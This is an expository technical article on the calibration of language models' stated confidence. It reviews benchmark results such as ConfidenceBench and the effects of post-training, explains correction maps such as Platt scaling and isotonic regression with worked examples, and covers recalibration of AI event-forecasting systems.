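*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported in 2022 that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but that adjusting a single number largely corrected this on several tests. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and the version trained to imitate example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

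Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to five pretrained models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions assigned a probability of at least 95% to a wrong answer 10 to 35 times as often. Part of that increase arose because they were highly confident more often in general, since confident right answers increased too. The share of confident answers that were right is a fairer comparison, and it was 96–97% in the pretrained models and, calculated from the same counts, 74–89% after post-training. Formatting the questions as a chat explains only some of the change, because without it the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones.

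Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured three signals in six open models, using a multiple-choice exam. These are the average calibration errors (ECE):

| Signal | Pretrained | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Second pass | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Verbalized percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The verbalized figures look worse than they would in ordinary use. The models had to rate all four options separately, and three of the four were wrong, so a model that gave every option 86% would have an ECE of 0.61. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite earlier work in which post-trained models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities. How the signals rank on calibration therefore depends on the models and the test, but post-training made all three less calibrated on average.

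Pretrained models can help repair the damage that post-training does to calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adjust a post-trained model's confidence to match its pretrained version's, without graded answers. The method uses only questions on which the two models give the same answer, because otherwise their confidence refers to different answers. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, it cut the ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%.

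Developers can also change the reward used in training. Finlay and colleagues add a Brier score for stated confidence to the reward for right answers. They keep the reward for right answers because a model could otherwise score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. On mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had less than half the ECE of the best version trained to state confidence only once.

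### ConfidenceBench

Users of commercial models usually have only the stated percentage, and that is what ConfidenceBench measures. In July 2026 ffrench-Constant and colleagues reported results for 15 models, each of which answered the 200 private questions three times. The questions come in four types, 50 of each:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over
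- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- single words from well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter
- facts that a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

The table shows some of the results. The skill scores, calculated here from the published figures, use each model's own accuracy as the base rate.

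| | Brier score | Right | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.35 |
| Calibrated guessing | 0.1875 | 25% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | −0.48 |

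Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score because Gemini was right more often, while Claude's percentages better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, did better than every model at this separation. Mixing easy calculations with unknowable facts makes it easier, because recognising the type of question is enough to tell many right answers from wrong ones.

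Nearly all the models did well on the calculations and gave suitable confidence. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models gave 25% as their confidence but guessed right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than calibrated guessing on every type of question. It was most overconfident on the spatial and single-word questions, and nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types.

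Newer models were not always better calibrated. Anthropic's Opus models improved with each version, from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, but Flash-Lite did worse than either of the older Gemini 2.5 models. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, scoring 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Some comparisons are harder to interpret because OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often declined to quote copyrighted texts, and the benchmark counted each refusal as a random guess at 25%.

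### Models released since

Later models show the same variety. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* includes a chart-reading quiz with 34 questions in three variants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared very well calibrated on the quiz, stating 97.9% confidence on average and answering 97.1% correctly. But on the harder document questions, it was right 82.9% of the time when it had only the relevant documents to search, and 78.9% when they were buried among others. According to the paper, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts, stating 89.3% and answering 97.1% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, stated 97.8% and answered 84.3% correctly.

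On the open mathematics problems, Khaitan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than always saying 50%. The estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to attempt, since the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on invented cases whose true probabilities can be calculated, so luck in individual outcomes does not affect the scores. For example, one memo describes a manuscript that has an 86% chance of acceptance. Sixteen models read such memos, along with 25 earlier cases and their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities for manuscripts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest for loan defaults and for covert messages between AI systems. More expensive models were not consistently better, and more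 examples did not always help. When given 50 past cases instead of none, GPT-5.6 Luna improved on loan defaults, but its error on manuscripts, measured as log loss above the minimum possible, rose from 0.20 to 0.41.

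## Fitting a correction to graded answers

Once a model's past answers are graded, the next step is to fit a correction map g from stated probabilities p to corrected ones. Several standard maps use the log-odds, L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below.

### Five correction maps

| Map | Formula | Fitted numbers | Graded answers needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
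| Temperature scaling | L(g) = L(p)/T | 1 | Tens to hundreds | Cannot move a probability across 50% |
| Platt scaling | L(g) = a·L(p) + b | 2 | Hundreds | Fits badly if the errors follow another shape |
| Beta calibration | L(g) = a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p) + c | 3 | Hundreds, at many confidence levels | Erratic where there are few answers |
| Histogram binning | g = share of right answers in p's bin | 1 per bin | About 100 per bin | Jumps at bin edges and can reverse the order |
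| Isotonic regression | g = the non-decreasing steps closest to the outcomes | 1 per step | About 1,000 | Follows chance patterns in small records |

The numbers of graded answers are rough guides. A very overconfident model can benefit from a much smaller record.

Temperature scaling pulls all probabilities towards an even split if T is above 1, and pushes them away from it if T is below 1. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for multiple-choice questions, which divides the model's score for each option by T, then converts the scores back into probabilities. The T used is the one that gives the lowest log loss on the graded answers. When the only outcomes are right and wrong, an even split is 50%, so no T can correct a stated 90% to 20%. This is a serious limit for some models. Wu and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 8.5%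 of the time on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with an average confidence of roughly 90%. Temperature scaling could at best change its confidence to 50% on every answer.

Platt scaling removes this limit by adding an intercept b, which raises or lowers all the log-odds by the same amount. The fit is a logistic regression with the model's own log-odds as the only predictor. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every probability unchanged, while a slope of 0 gives every answer the same probability.

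Two different formulas are called Platt scaling. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to log-odds, as in the table. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the raw confidence, so that L(g) = w·p + β. The second version can handle a stated 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. But no choice of w and β leaves all probabilities unchanged, so it would distort the probabilities of a model that was already calibrated.

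Beta calibration lets the curve bend differently near 0% and near 100%. If a and b are equal, it reduces to Platt scaling with an intercept of c. The extra freedom helps if a model is, say, overconfident near 100% but accurate near 0%, provided the record has enough answers at both ends.

Histogram binning and isotonic regression assume no formula for the curve. Suppose a model is right on 12 of 20 answers at 70% confidence, 10 of 20 at 80% and 15 of 20 at 90%. Histogram binning with one bin per level turns these into 60%, 50% and 75%, so an answer at 80% now ranks below one at 70%. Isotonic regression minimises

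Σ (g(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²

over all functions g that never decrease. Whenever a higher level has a lower success rate than the level below it, the procedure merges the two. Here 70% and 80% both become 22 out of 40, or 55%, and 90% becomes 75%. If the five most confident answers in a small record all happen to be right, isotonic regression corrects such confidence to 100%, and the next mistake at that level has an infinite log loss.

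Lin and colleagues rejected both methods because they overfit records of the size typical in software engineering. Yeh and colleagues tried temperature scaling, Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression on five open models and found Platt scaling consistently the best.

### Platt scaling on 1,000 answers

In the example record used earlier, a model was right on 72% of 600 answers at 90% confidence and on 54% of 400 answers at 60%. The log-odds of the stated values are 2.197 and 0.405, and those of the observed frequencies are 0.944 and 0.160. With only two confidence levels, the fitted line passes through both points:

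2.197a + b = 0.944
0.405a + b = 0.160

Subtracting gives a = 0.784/1.792, or about 0.44, and b is then about −0.02. A stated 80% has log-odds of 1.386, which the correction changes to 0.438 × 1.386 − 0.017 = 0.590, or a probability of 64%. With more than two levels, a straight line would usually miss some of the points, and a computer would search for the slope and intercept with the lowest log loss.

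Because the map matches the observed frequencies, it lowers the Brier score from 0.2412 to 0.2203, the improvement calculated earlier. All of the improvement comes from the reliability term, and resolution does not change. The log loss falls from 0.711 to 0.632.

The other maps agree with Platt scaling at the two recorded levels but not elsewhere:

| Stated | Temperature (T = 2.33) | Platt | Beta, two equally good fits | Histogram, ten bins | Isotonic |
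|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 54% | 54% or 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 80% | 64% | 64% | 63% or 67% | No data | 54% to 72% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 72% or 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 99% | 88% | 88% | 90% or 76% | 72% | 72% |

Beta calibration fits three parameters to only two points, so many curves fit equally well. At a stated confidence of 80%, isotonic regression allows any corrected value from 54% to 72%, and software usually interpolates. The methods disagree most at 99%, a level the model never used in the record. Platt scaling on log-odds needs a cap when a model states 100%, as language models often do. A cap of 99.99% gives a corrected value of 98%, and a cap of 99.9999% gives 99.8%. Neither value is based on evidence of how often the model is right when it states 100%, so a record should include answers at that level.

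### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on whether each right answer ranks above, level with or below each wrong one.

Let the correction g be strictly increasing, and let p and q be the confidences of a right and a wrong answer. If p > q, then g(p) > g(q). If p = q, then g(p) = g(q). If p < q, then g(p) < g(q). Every pair counts the same after the correction as before it, so AUROC cannot change.

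Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps answers in the same order, because converting to log-odds, multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant and converting back to probabilities all preserve order. A negative slope would reverse the ranking, and would mean that the model was right less often when it was more confident. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but it can create ties, as it did with the answers at 70% and 80% above. AUROC counts a tied pair as one half whether its original order was right or wrong, so ties can move it slightly in either direction.

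A user who checks the 100 least certain answers will therefore pick the same 100 with or without a strictly increasing correction. The correction matters to users who act only when the probability passes a threshold. In the example, someone who wants answers with at least a 70% chance of being right should accept only those with a stated confidence of about 88% or more.

### Adding other predictors

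Like a MOS equation, a correction for a language model can use several predictors:

L(g) = b + a·L(p) + c·(agreement) + d·(answer length) + (a constant for the topic)

Suppose repeated samples mostly agreed for 400 of the example's 600 answers at 90% confidence and disagreed for the other 200. Of the 400 answers with agreement, 328 were right (82%). Of the 200 with disagreement, 104 were right (52%). A correction that uses agreement can assign the two groups different confidence levels. This lowers the Brier score further, from 0.2203 to 0.2083, and raises resolution from 0.0078 to 0.0198 and AUROC from 0.595 to 0.654. The 200 answers with disagreement now rank below the answers to which the model gave only 60% confidence. A map from stated confidence alone could not reorder them this way.

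That example is invented, and an early test on real models was less encouraging. The 2021 paper *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, by Jiang, Araki and colleagues, compared temperature scaling with decision trees that also used the lengths of the question and answer, how unusual the question's wording was, and how evenly the model spread its probability over the candidate answers. On one group of multiple-choice tests, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.049, and the trees lowered it to 0.055. On a harder exam, temperature scaling lowered it from 0.144 to 0.075, and the trees lowered it to 0.088. The trees did better only on questions whose answers had to be found in a passage, with an ECE of 0.103 against 0.107 for temperature scaling. But ECE does not measure resolution, so the comparison could have missed the main benefit of extra predictors. The models are also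 very old by the field's standards.

Lin and colleagues used the topic differently, fitting a separate Platt map, with its own slope and intercept, to each cluster of similar cases. The models had to revise computer code to fix bugs, close security holes or carry out a reviewer's request. Cases were clustered by the text of the input and output and by the raw confidence. A case that belonged to no cluster got the map for the whole task or kept its raw confidence. Across 14 models, separate maps did better than a single one, mainly for reviewers' requests.

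Lin and colleagues also tried five raw signals and found that the lowest single token probability worked best. Most of the text in a code revision is easy to predict, so averaging all the token probabilities hides the few uncertain choices that decide whether the revision works. Earlier researchers had applied Platt scaling to averaged token probabilities for bug repair, but nearly every repair ended up with the same confidence, so the scores didn't help in choosing which repairs to check.

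### Well calibrated but of little use

Wu and colleagues got nearly the same result with factual questions. They fitted an isotonic map to 1,000 graded SimpleQA answers from each of five models, then tested it on another 1,000. Besides ECE, they report their Behavioral Alignment Score, on which a user who never relies on the model scores zero. The last column, calculated here from each model's accuracy in the main test, is the score for giving every answer the base rate as its confidence.

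| | Right | ECE before | ECE after | Score before | Score after | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

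Judged by ECE, the correction is a triumph. The decision score also improves enormously, but it stops at about zero.

The large negative scores came from wrong answers stated with near certainty. The correction lowers those confidences to near the model's accuracy, which removes almost all of the penalty. But if nearly every answer has a corrected confidence below 20%, nearly all users will decline almost all of the answers, so they avoid losses but get almost no benefit from the model.

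The arithmetic sets a limit on what calibration alone can achieve here. A model that is right with frequency r and always states r has an expected score of

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

which is close to r²/2 when r is small. For Llama, with r = 0.194, that is 0.020. If Llama could tell its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, and stated 100% for the right ones and 0% for the rest, it would score 0.194. The isotonic map reached 0.024. Almost all the remaining gap is a lack of resolution.

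Changing the question achieved part of the improvement without any graded answers. Wu and colleagues asked each model for three candidate answers with probabilities that added up to one, and took the likeliest. Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.86 to −0.42, though both were still worse than not using the model at all.

### Judging biological hypotheses

A correction helps a model more if the model ranks its cases well. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells.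 The model received the results of related experiments, between two and 16 in the main test, and gave the probability that an unseen experiment would support the hypothesis. Each area had 2,000 test cases, and half the hypotheses were supported.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But both had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that hypotheses were supported more often than the stated probabilities implied.

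The test's design probably explains part of this. Igoe and colleagues chose cases so that half were positive, but in the source data only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and the cells need the gene in about 10% of the pairs of gene and cell line. A scientist who knew the field but not how the cases were selected would start from a low probability too. Claude Opus 5 was much better calibrated on the genetic associations, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. Its Brier score was 0.202 there, against 0.338 for the drug experiments. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse.

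Igoe and colleagues then fitted Platt scaling separately in each area. They split the cases randomly into two halves, fitted the correction on one half and applied it to the other, then swapped the halves, so that they never corrected a case using a fit that included it. They did the same for Ibis0, their retrained versions of the open model Qwen3-30B. One version of Ibis0 states a probability in text, and training rewarded it according to the Brier score. Another, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text, and training minimised its log loss.

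| | Brier before | Brier after | Reliability before | Reliability after | Resolution before | Resolution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| Ibis0, stated probability | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
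| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.080 |

A correction with two fitted numbers per area removed nearly all the miscalibration of the commercial models. Before the correction they did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and afterward they did clearly better. Resolution hardly changed, and it changed at all only because the decomposition sorts forecasts into ten bins and the correction moved some forecasts into a different bin. AUROC changed by at most 0.003 for any model, and only because the two halves had slightly different correction maps.

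After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as well calibrated as the retrained models. The classifier still had a better Brier score, 0.171 against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, because training had also taught it to separate supported from unsupported hypotheses. Igoe and colleagues trained on 32,000 cases with known outcomes per area, while each Platt map needed about 1,000. This weakens their argument that recalibration cannot replace training because it needs such cases. The retrained model also had some help from overlap in the data. For 53% of the test cases on genetic associations, the result had appeared as evidence in the training or validation material. Excluding overlapping cases in all three areas changed the retrained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

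Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third. The result shows how well retraining carries over to a new area, but it isn't direct evidence of whether a Platt map would.

| Area left out of training | Brier, untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two areas | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
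| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in reliability carried over to the area left out, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution did. The model had learned a sensible scale for its probabilities but had not learned to rank hypotheses in an unfamiliar area. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the scale may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in each of the three areas were true. In two of the three areas, the model's probabilities were still worse than always answering 50%.

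A simple correction sometimes calibrates a model better than retraining does. Jin and colleagues developed a training method that discourages a model from concentrating its probability on one answer, and compared it with temperature scaling on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the graded questions and the test questions came from the same collection, temperature scaling was better for all four models. For a version of Llama 3.1, ECE was 2.2% with temperature scaling and 17.5% with retraining. On other kinds of questions, retraining was better for three of the four models.

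### How many graded answers are enough

If a model's true success rate at some confidence level is q, the observed rate in n graded answers has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/n)

and falls within about two standard errors of q in 95% of samples. For q = 70%, the margins are:

| Graded answers at that level | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.2 points |

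Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. The formula assumes the answers are independent, so grading five replies to the same question adds much less information than grading one reply to each of five questions.

In the example record, the observed 72% has a margin of error of 3.6 points, and the observed 54% has a margin of 4.9 points. The Platt slope of 0.44 could therefore plausibly be between 0.29 and 0.59. The corrected value for a stated 80% could be between 61% and 67%, a range narrow enough for most purposes. A stated 99% is well outside the recorded levels. Its corrected value could be between 82% and 92%, and that range assumes the straight line holds that far.

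With 100 answers in the same proportions, the slope could be anything from −0.03 to 0.91. Such a record barely shows that the model is overconfident, and it doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with better answers. A stated 80% could correspond to anything between 54% and 73%.

An imprecise map can still be worth using. When the observed rate from n answers replaces the stated probability, sampling error adds q(1 − q)/n on average to the Brier score of new answers at that level. For the two levels in the example, the overall increase is 0.45/N, where N is the size of the whole record. The correction also removes a reliability term of 0.0209, so it improves the score on average once N exceeds about 22. With 100 answers, sampling error adds 0.0045 and most of the gain remains.

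The net gain from a correction depends on the number of fitted values and the size of the fault. Each fitted value worsens the expected score by roughly 0.2/N, where N is the number of answers. Fitting separate rates for ten bins to a record of 100 answers would worsen it by about 0.02, cancelling nearly the whole gain in the example. The version of Ibis0 that states its probability had a reliability term of only 0.002, so a Platt map, which fits two values, would need about 200 answers to offset the loss from fitting.

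Wu and colleagues varied the number of graded answers used to correct GPT-oss-120B's confidence. Without correction, the ECE was 64.2%. It fell to 23.9% with an isotonic map fitted to ten answers, 13.7% with 25, 6.3% with 50, 9.3% with 100 and 6.0% with 1,000. They conclude that 50 to 100 answers are nearly enough. The map from 50 answers did better than the one from 100, which suggests that luck played a part.

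This was also an easy case. The model was right about 12% of the time and its confidence was little guide to which answers were right, so fitting the map mainly meant estimating one number. With 50 answers, the standard error of a 12% success rate is 4.6 points, close to the error that remained. If a model's accuracy really differed between confidence levels, measuring those differences would take more answers. Sampling error with 1,000 answers would explain much less than 6.0%, so the questions used for fitting and testing may have differed in difficulty.

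### What counts as a right answer

A correction map predicts the grade that an answer would get. If the grading standard changes, so does the meaning of the corrected probability.

Lin and colleagues graded code revisions in three ways. The strictest accepted a revision only if it matched the programmer's own solution, ignoring spaces. A lenient one accepted any revision that left the programmer with less editing to do. The third, used for security fixes, ran a program that checks code for known faults and accepted a revision if it cleared the original alarm without setting off another. A working fix written in a different style fails the strict test but passes this check. A revision given 40% confidence by a correction fitted to the strict grades could therefore be quite likely to work.

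The biology grades have a similar limit. A hypothesis counted as unsupported if the experiment was inconclusive, as it was in about two-thirds of the negative cases on drug effects. So the corrected figure is the probability that a particular experiment will pass a statistical threshold. The probability that the hypothesis is true may well be higher.

Graders also make plain mistakes. Suppose a grader marks a share α of the wrong answers as right, and a share β of the right answers as wrong. If the true success rate is q, the record will show

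q′ = q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α

With α and β both at 5%, a true rate of 95% appears as 90.5% and a true rate of 10% appears as 14%. Random errors of this kind pull every rate towards 50%, so a well-calibrated model looks overconfident at high confidence. In the example record, they would lower the Platt slope from 0.44 to 0.39, and the corrected value for a stated 99% from 88% to 85%. A larger record does not help, because the error is the same however many answers the grader marks. If someone measures α and β on a sample of carefully checked answers, they can recover the true rate:

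q = (q′ − α)/(1 − α − β)

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the SimpleQA answers, giving it the correct answer each time. People checked 200 of its grades and agreed with all of them. That is good evidence, but a grader with an error rate of 1.5% would still make no mistakes in 200 grades about one time in twenty. If the grader accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from a model that is right 9% of the time, the model's recorded accuracy would rise to 10.4%.

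Grading is harder when there is no answer key or when the record needs cleaning. Lin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove unsuitable examples from a large collection of code reviews. In a check of 50 examples, 88% of its decisions were correct, which is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 94%.

Grading errors that depend on confidence do more damage than random ones. If an AI judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it sounds certain, too many high-confidence answers will be marked right, and the map will leave the model overconfident. Testing the map on new answers won't reveal this fault if the same judge grades them, because the corrected probabilities will match the judge's grades. Detecting the fault requires a second, independent set of grades, with enough wrong answers at high confidence to measure how often the judge accepts them.

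## Correcting language models that forecast events

Language models can also forecast events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. This is the use of recalibration for language models that most resembles weather forecasting. The model's answer is itself a probability, so nobody has to extract a separate confidence figure. A price, a date or an official announcement usually settles the outcome later, without anyone having to grade free text. The forecast also doesn't affect whether the event happens, so the Brier scores of forecasters who answer the same questions are directly comparable.

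### Fewer outcomes, and less independent ones

A weather service receives new outcomes every day from thousands of stations. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for event forecasting, releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half ask whether a figure such as a share price will be higher on certain future dates. Some questions can stay open until 2050. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) used two rounds from late 2025. More than five months after the first round, only about 100 of its 250 market questions had an outcome.

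The questions are also very diverse, ranging from chess ratings to armed conflicts, so few past cases closely resemble a new one. And many outcomes are correlated. If a share price jumps, it will probably be higher next week and next month too, and a market crash settles dozens of questions at once. If N records come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, they tell us about as much about the average outcome as

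N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent records. Murphy's data include 591 records from 200 questions about such figures, or roughly three per question. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 300. Neighbouring weather stations have the same problem, but their archives are much longer.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that combines several forecasts and then corrects the result. Ten copies of a language model, OpenAI's o3 in the main tests, search the news separately and each produce a probability. A supervising model then runs further searches to resolve disagreements among them. The system uses this model's revised forecast instead of the ten copies' average only if the model has high confidence in the change. Finally, a correction map adjusts the resulting probability.

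The main test used 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. Since the outcomes were already known, the system had to use only news from before the forecast date, which is hard to ensure. One search tool, set to exclude anything after 21 July 2024, returned a share price from July 2025 because the web page displayed live prices. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information, and that this hardly affected the scores. But when they tried another model, 17% of its searches returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions in that test and making its excellent score meaningless. Leaks can also undermine recalibration, because they make past forecasts look more accurate than live ones will be. A recalibration map fitted to those past forecasts would leave the live ones overconfident.

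A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 on the 498 questions (lower is better), and the average of ten scored 0.1140. In another test, most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasts. A language model that read all ten and combined them scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. The supervisor that ran its own searches scored 0.1125.

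Alur and colleagues then compared correction methods. They fixed some in advance, fitted some to the other questions in the same set, and fitted some to a separate set. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted to the same set | Fitted to a different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremizing the log-odds | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
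| Least-squares line | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |
| None | 0.1140 | | |

Extremizing means pushing a probability away from 50%, towards 0 or 100%. The version in the table averages the log-odds L of the n forecasts and multiplies the result by a number d greater than 1:

L(g) = d · (1/n) Σ L(pᵢ)

This is Platt scaling with slope d and no intercept, applied to the average of the log-odds. The Platt row starts from the ordinary average of the probabilities instead. For the fixed versions, Alur and colleagues took d = √3 (about 1.73) from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. This slope turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 95% into 99.4%.

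The fixed slope needed no past outcomes, yet it did almost as well as a Platt map fitted to the rest of the set. Isotonic regression has many more values to fit, and it lost most of its benefit on a different set of questions. A straight line helped little, probably because a line steep enough to stretch the middle of the range overshoots 0% and 100% at the ends. It is unclear how much Platt scaling contributed, because Alur and colleagues give the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system with its supervisor.

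Forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80% improved most. The map hardly moves forecasts near 50%, and those near 0 or 100% have little room to improve. Extremizing, or moving forecasts away from 50%, increases the error when a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. If 60% becomes 67% and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.11, but if it doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.36 to 0.45. The change lowers the average error only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time.

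### Why averages need pushing outwards

An average of well-calibrated forecasts can be underconfident, because the forecasters may know different things. Suppose that a certain kind of event happens half the time. Two analysts each watch for a different warning sign. Each sign appears in 70% of the cases where the event is coming and 30% of the cases where it is not, independently of the other. An analyst who sees her sign says 70%, and she is calibrated. When both see their signs, the average is also 70%, but the event follows on

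0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

of those occasions. In log-odds, 84% is exactly twice as far from 50% as 70% is, so the right value of d is 2. If both analysts had watched the same sign, 70% would have been correct and d should be 1. Real forecasters share some of their information, so the best value usually lies somewhere in between.

Random errors have a similar effect near the ends of the scale, where a forecast has much more room to err towards the middle than away from it. In Murphy's example, four of five runs give 95%, and the fifth fails and defaults to 50%. The average probability is 86%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 91%, which is one reason to use log-odds.

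Random error makes extreme single forecasts overconfident. A 95% forecast from one run may reflect strong evidence, or it may reflect too much weight on one article. Many of the most extreme forecasts contain this kind of error, so events given a 95% chance happen less often than that, and the correction should pull such forecasts towards the middle. Averaging several runs cancels much of this error.

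Alur and colleagues give hedging by language models as a third reason for pushing forecasts outwards. In one example, a model forecast whether a swimming world record would still stand a month later. Its calculation implied a chance above 99%, but it lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise within a month, and it did, but such an index rises in about 61% of months, so 60% may have been a good forecast.

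Other tests found the opposite fault, overconfidence. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found it in seven models asked for one forecast per question. Averaging ten forecasts from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lowered its expected calibration error only from 0.111 to 0.097, so most of the error was common to all ten. A fixed slope of 1.73 would probably have made such forecasts worse. The slope therefore needs to be fitted to the track record, which may show that forecasts should move away from 50% (a slope above 1) or towards it (a slope below 1).

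### One map with an offset for each source

ForecastBench questions come from nine sources, and the errors differ between them. Murphy's system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. Murphy corrects for this with hierarchical Platt scaling:

L(g) = a·L(p) + b + δₛ

All sources share the slope a and the intercept b, and each source s has its own offset δₛ. The fit minimises log loss plus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared offsets. A source with few records keeps an offset near zero, because a large one would add more to the penalty than it took off the log loss. One forecasting site had only ten questions, none of which resolved "yes". Without the penalty, its best-fitting offset would be minus infinity, and every later forecast for that site would become 0%.

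Weather services faced the same choice between pooled and local equations. A pooled MOS equation corresponds to setting every offset to zero, and a separate equation for each station corresponds to giving every source its own slope and intercept. The equation for frozen precipitation is the closest match to Murphy's method. It used one slope for all stations but measured the forecast temperature against each station's own rain–snow threshold, which is an offset in a logistic equation. Murphy's method adds the penalty, which matters more when a source has 20 questions than when a station has several winters of data.

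The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported clear gains on a Brier Index, where 100 is a perfect score. Both systems in the table also received the market price or, for questions without one, the base rate for that kind of question.

| | No correction | One map for all | Map with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with search | 81.0 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Model alone | 74.7 | 74.5 | 78.2 |

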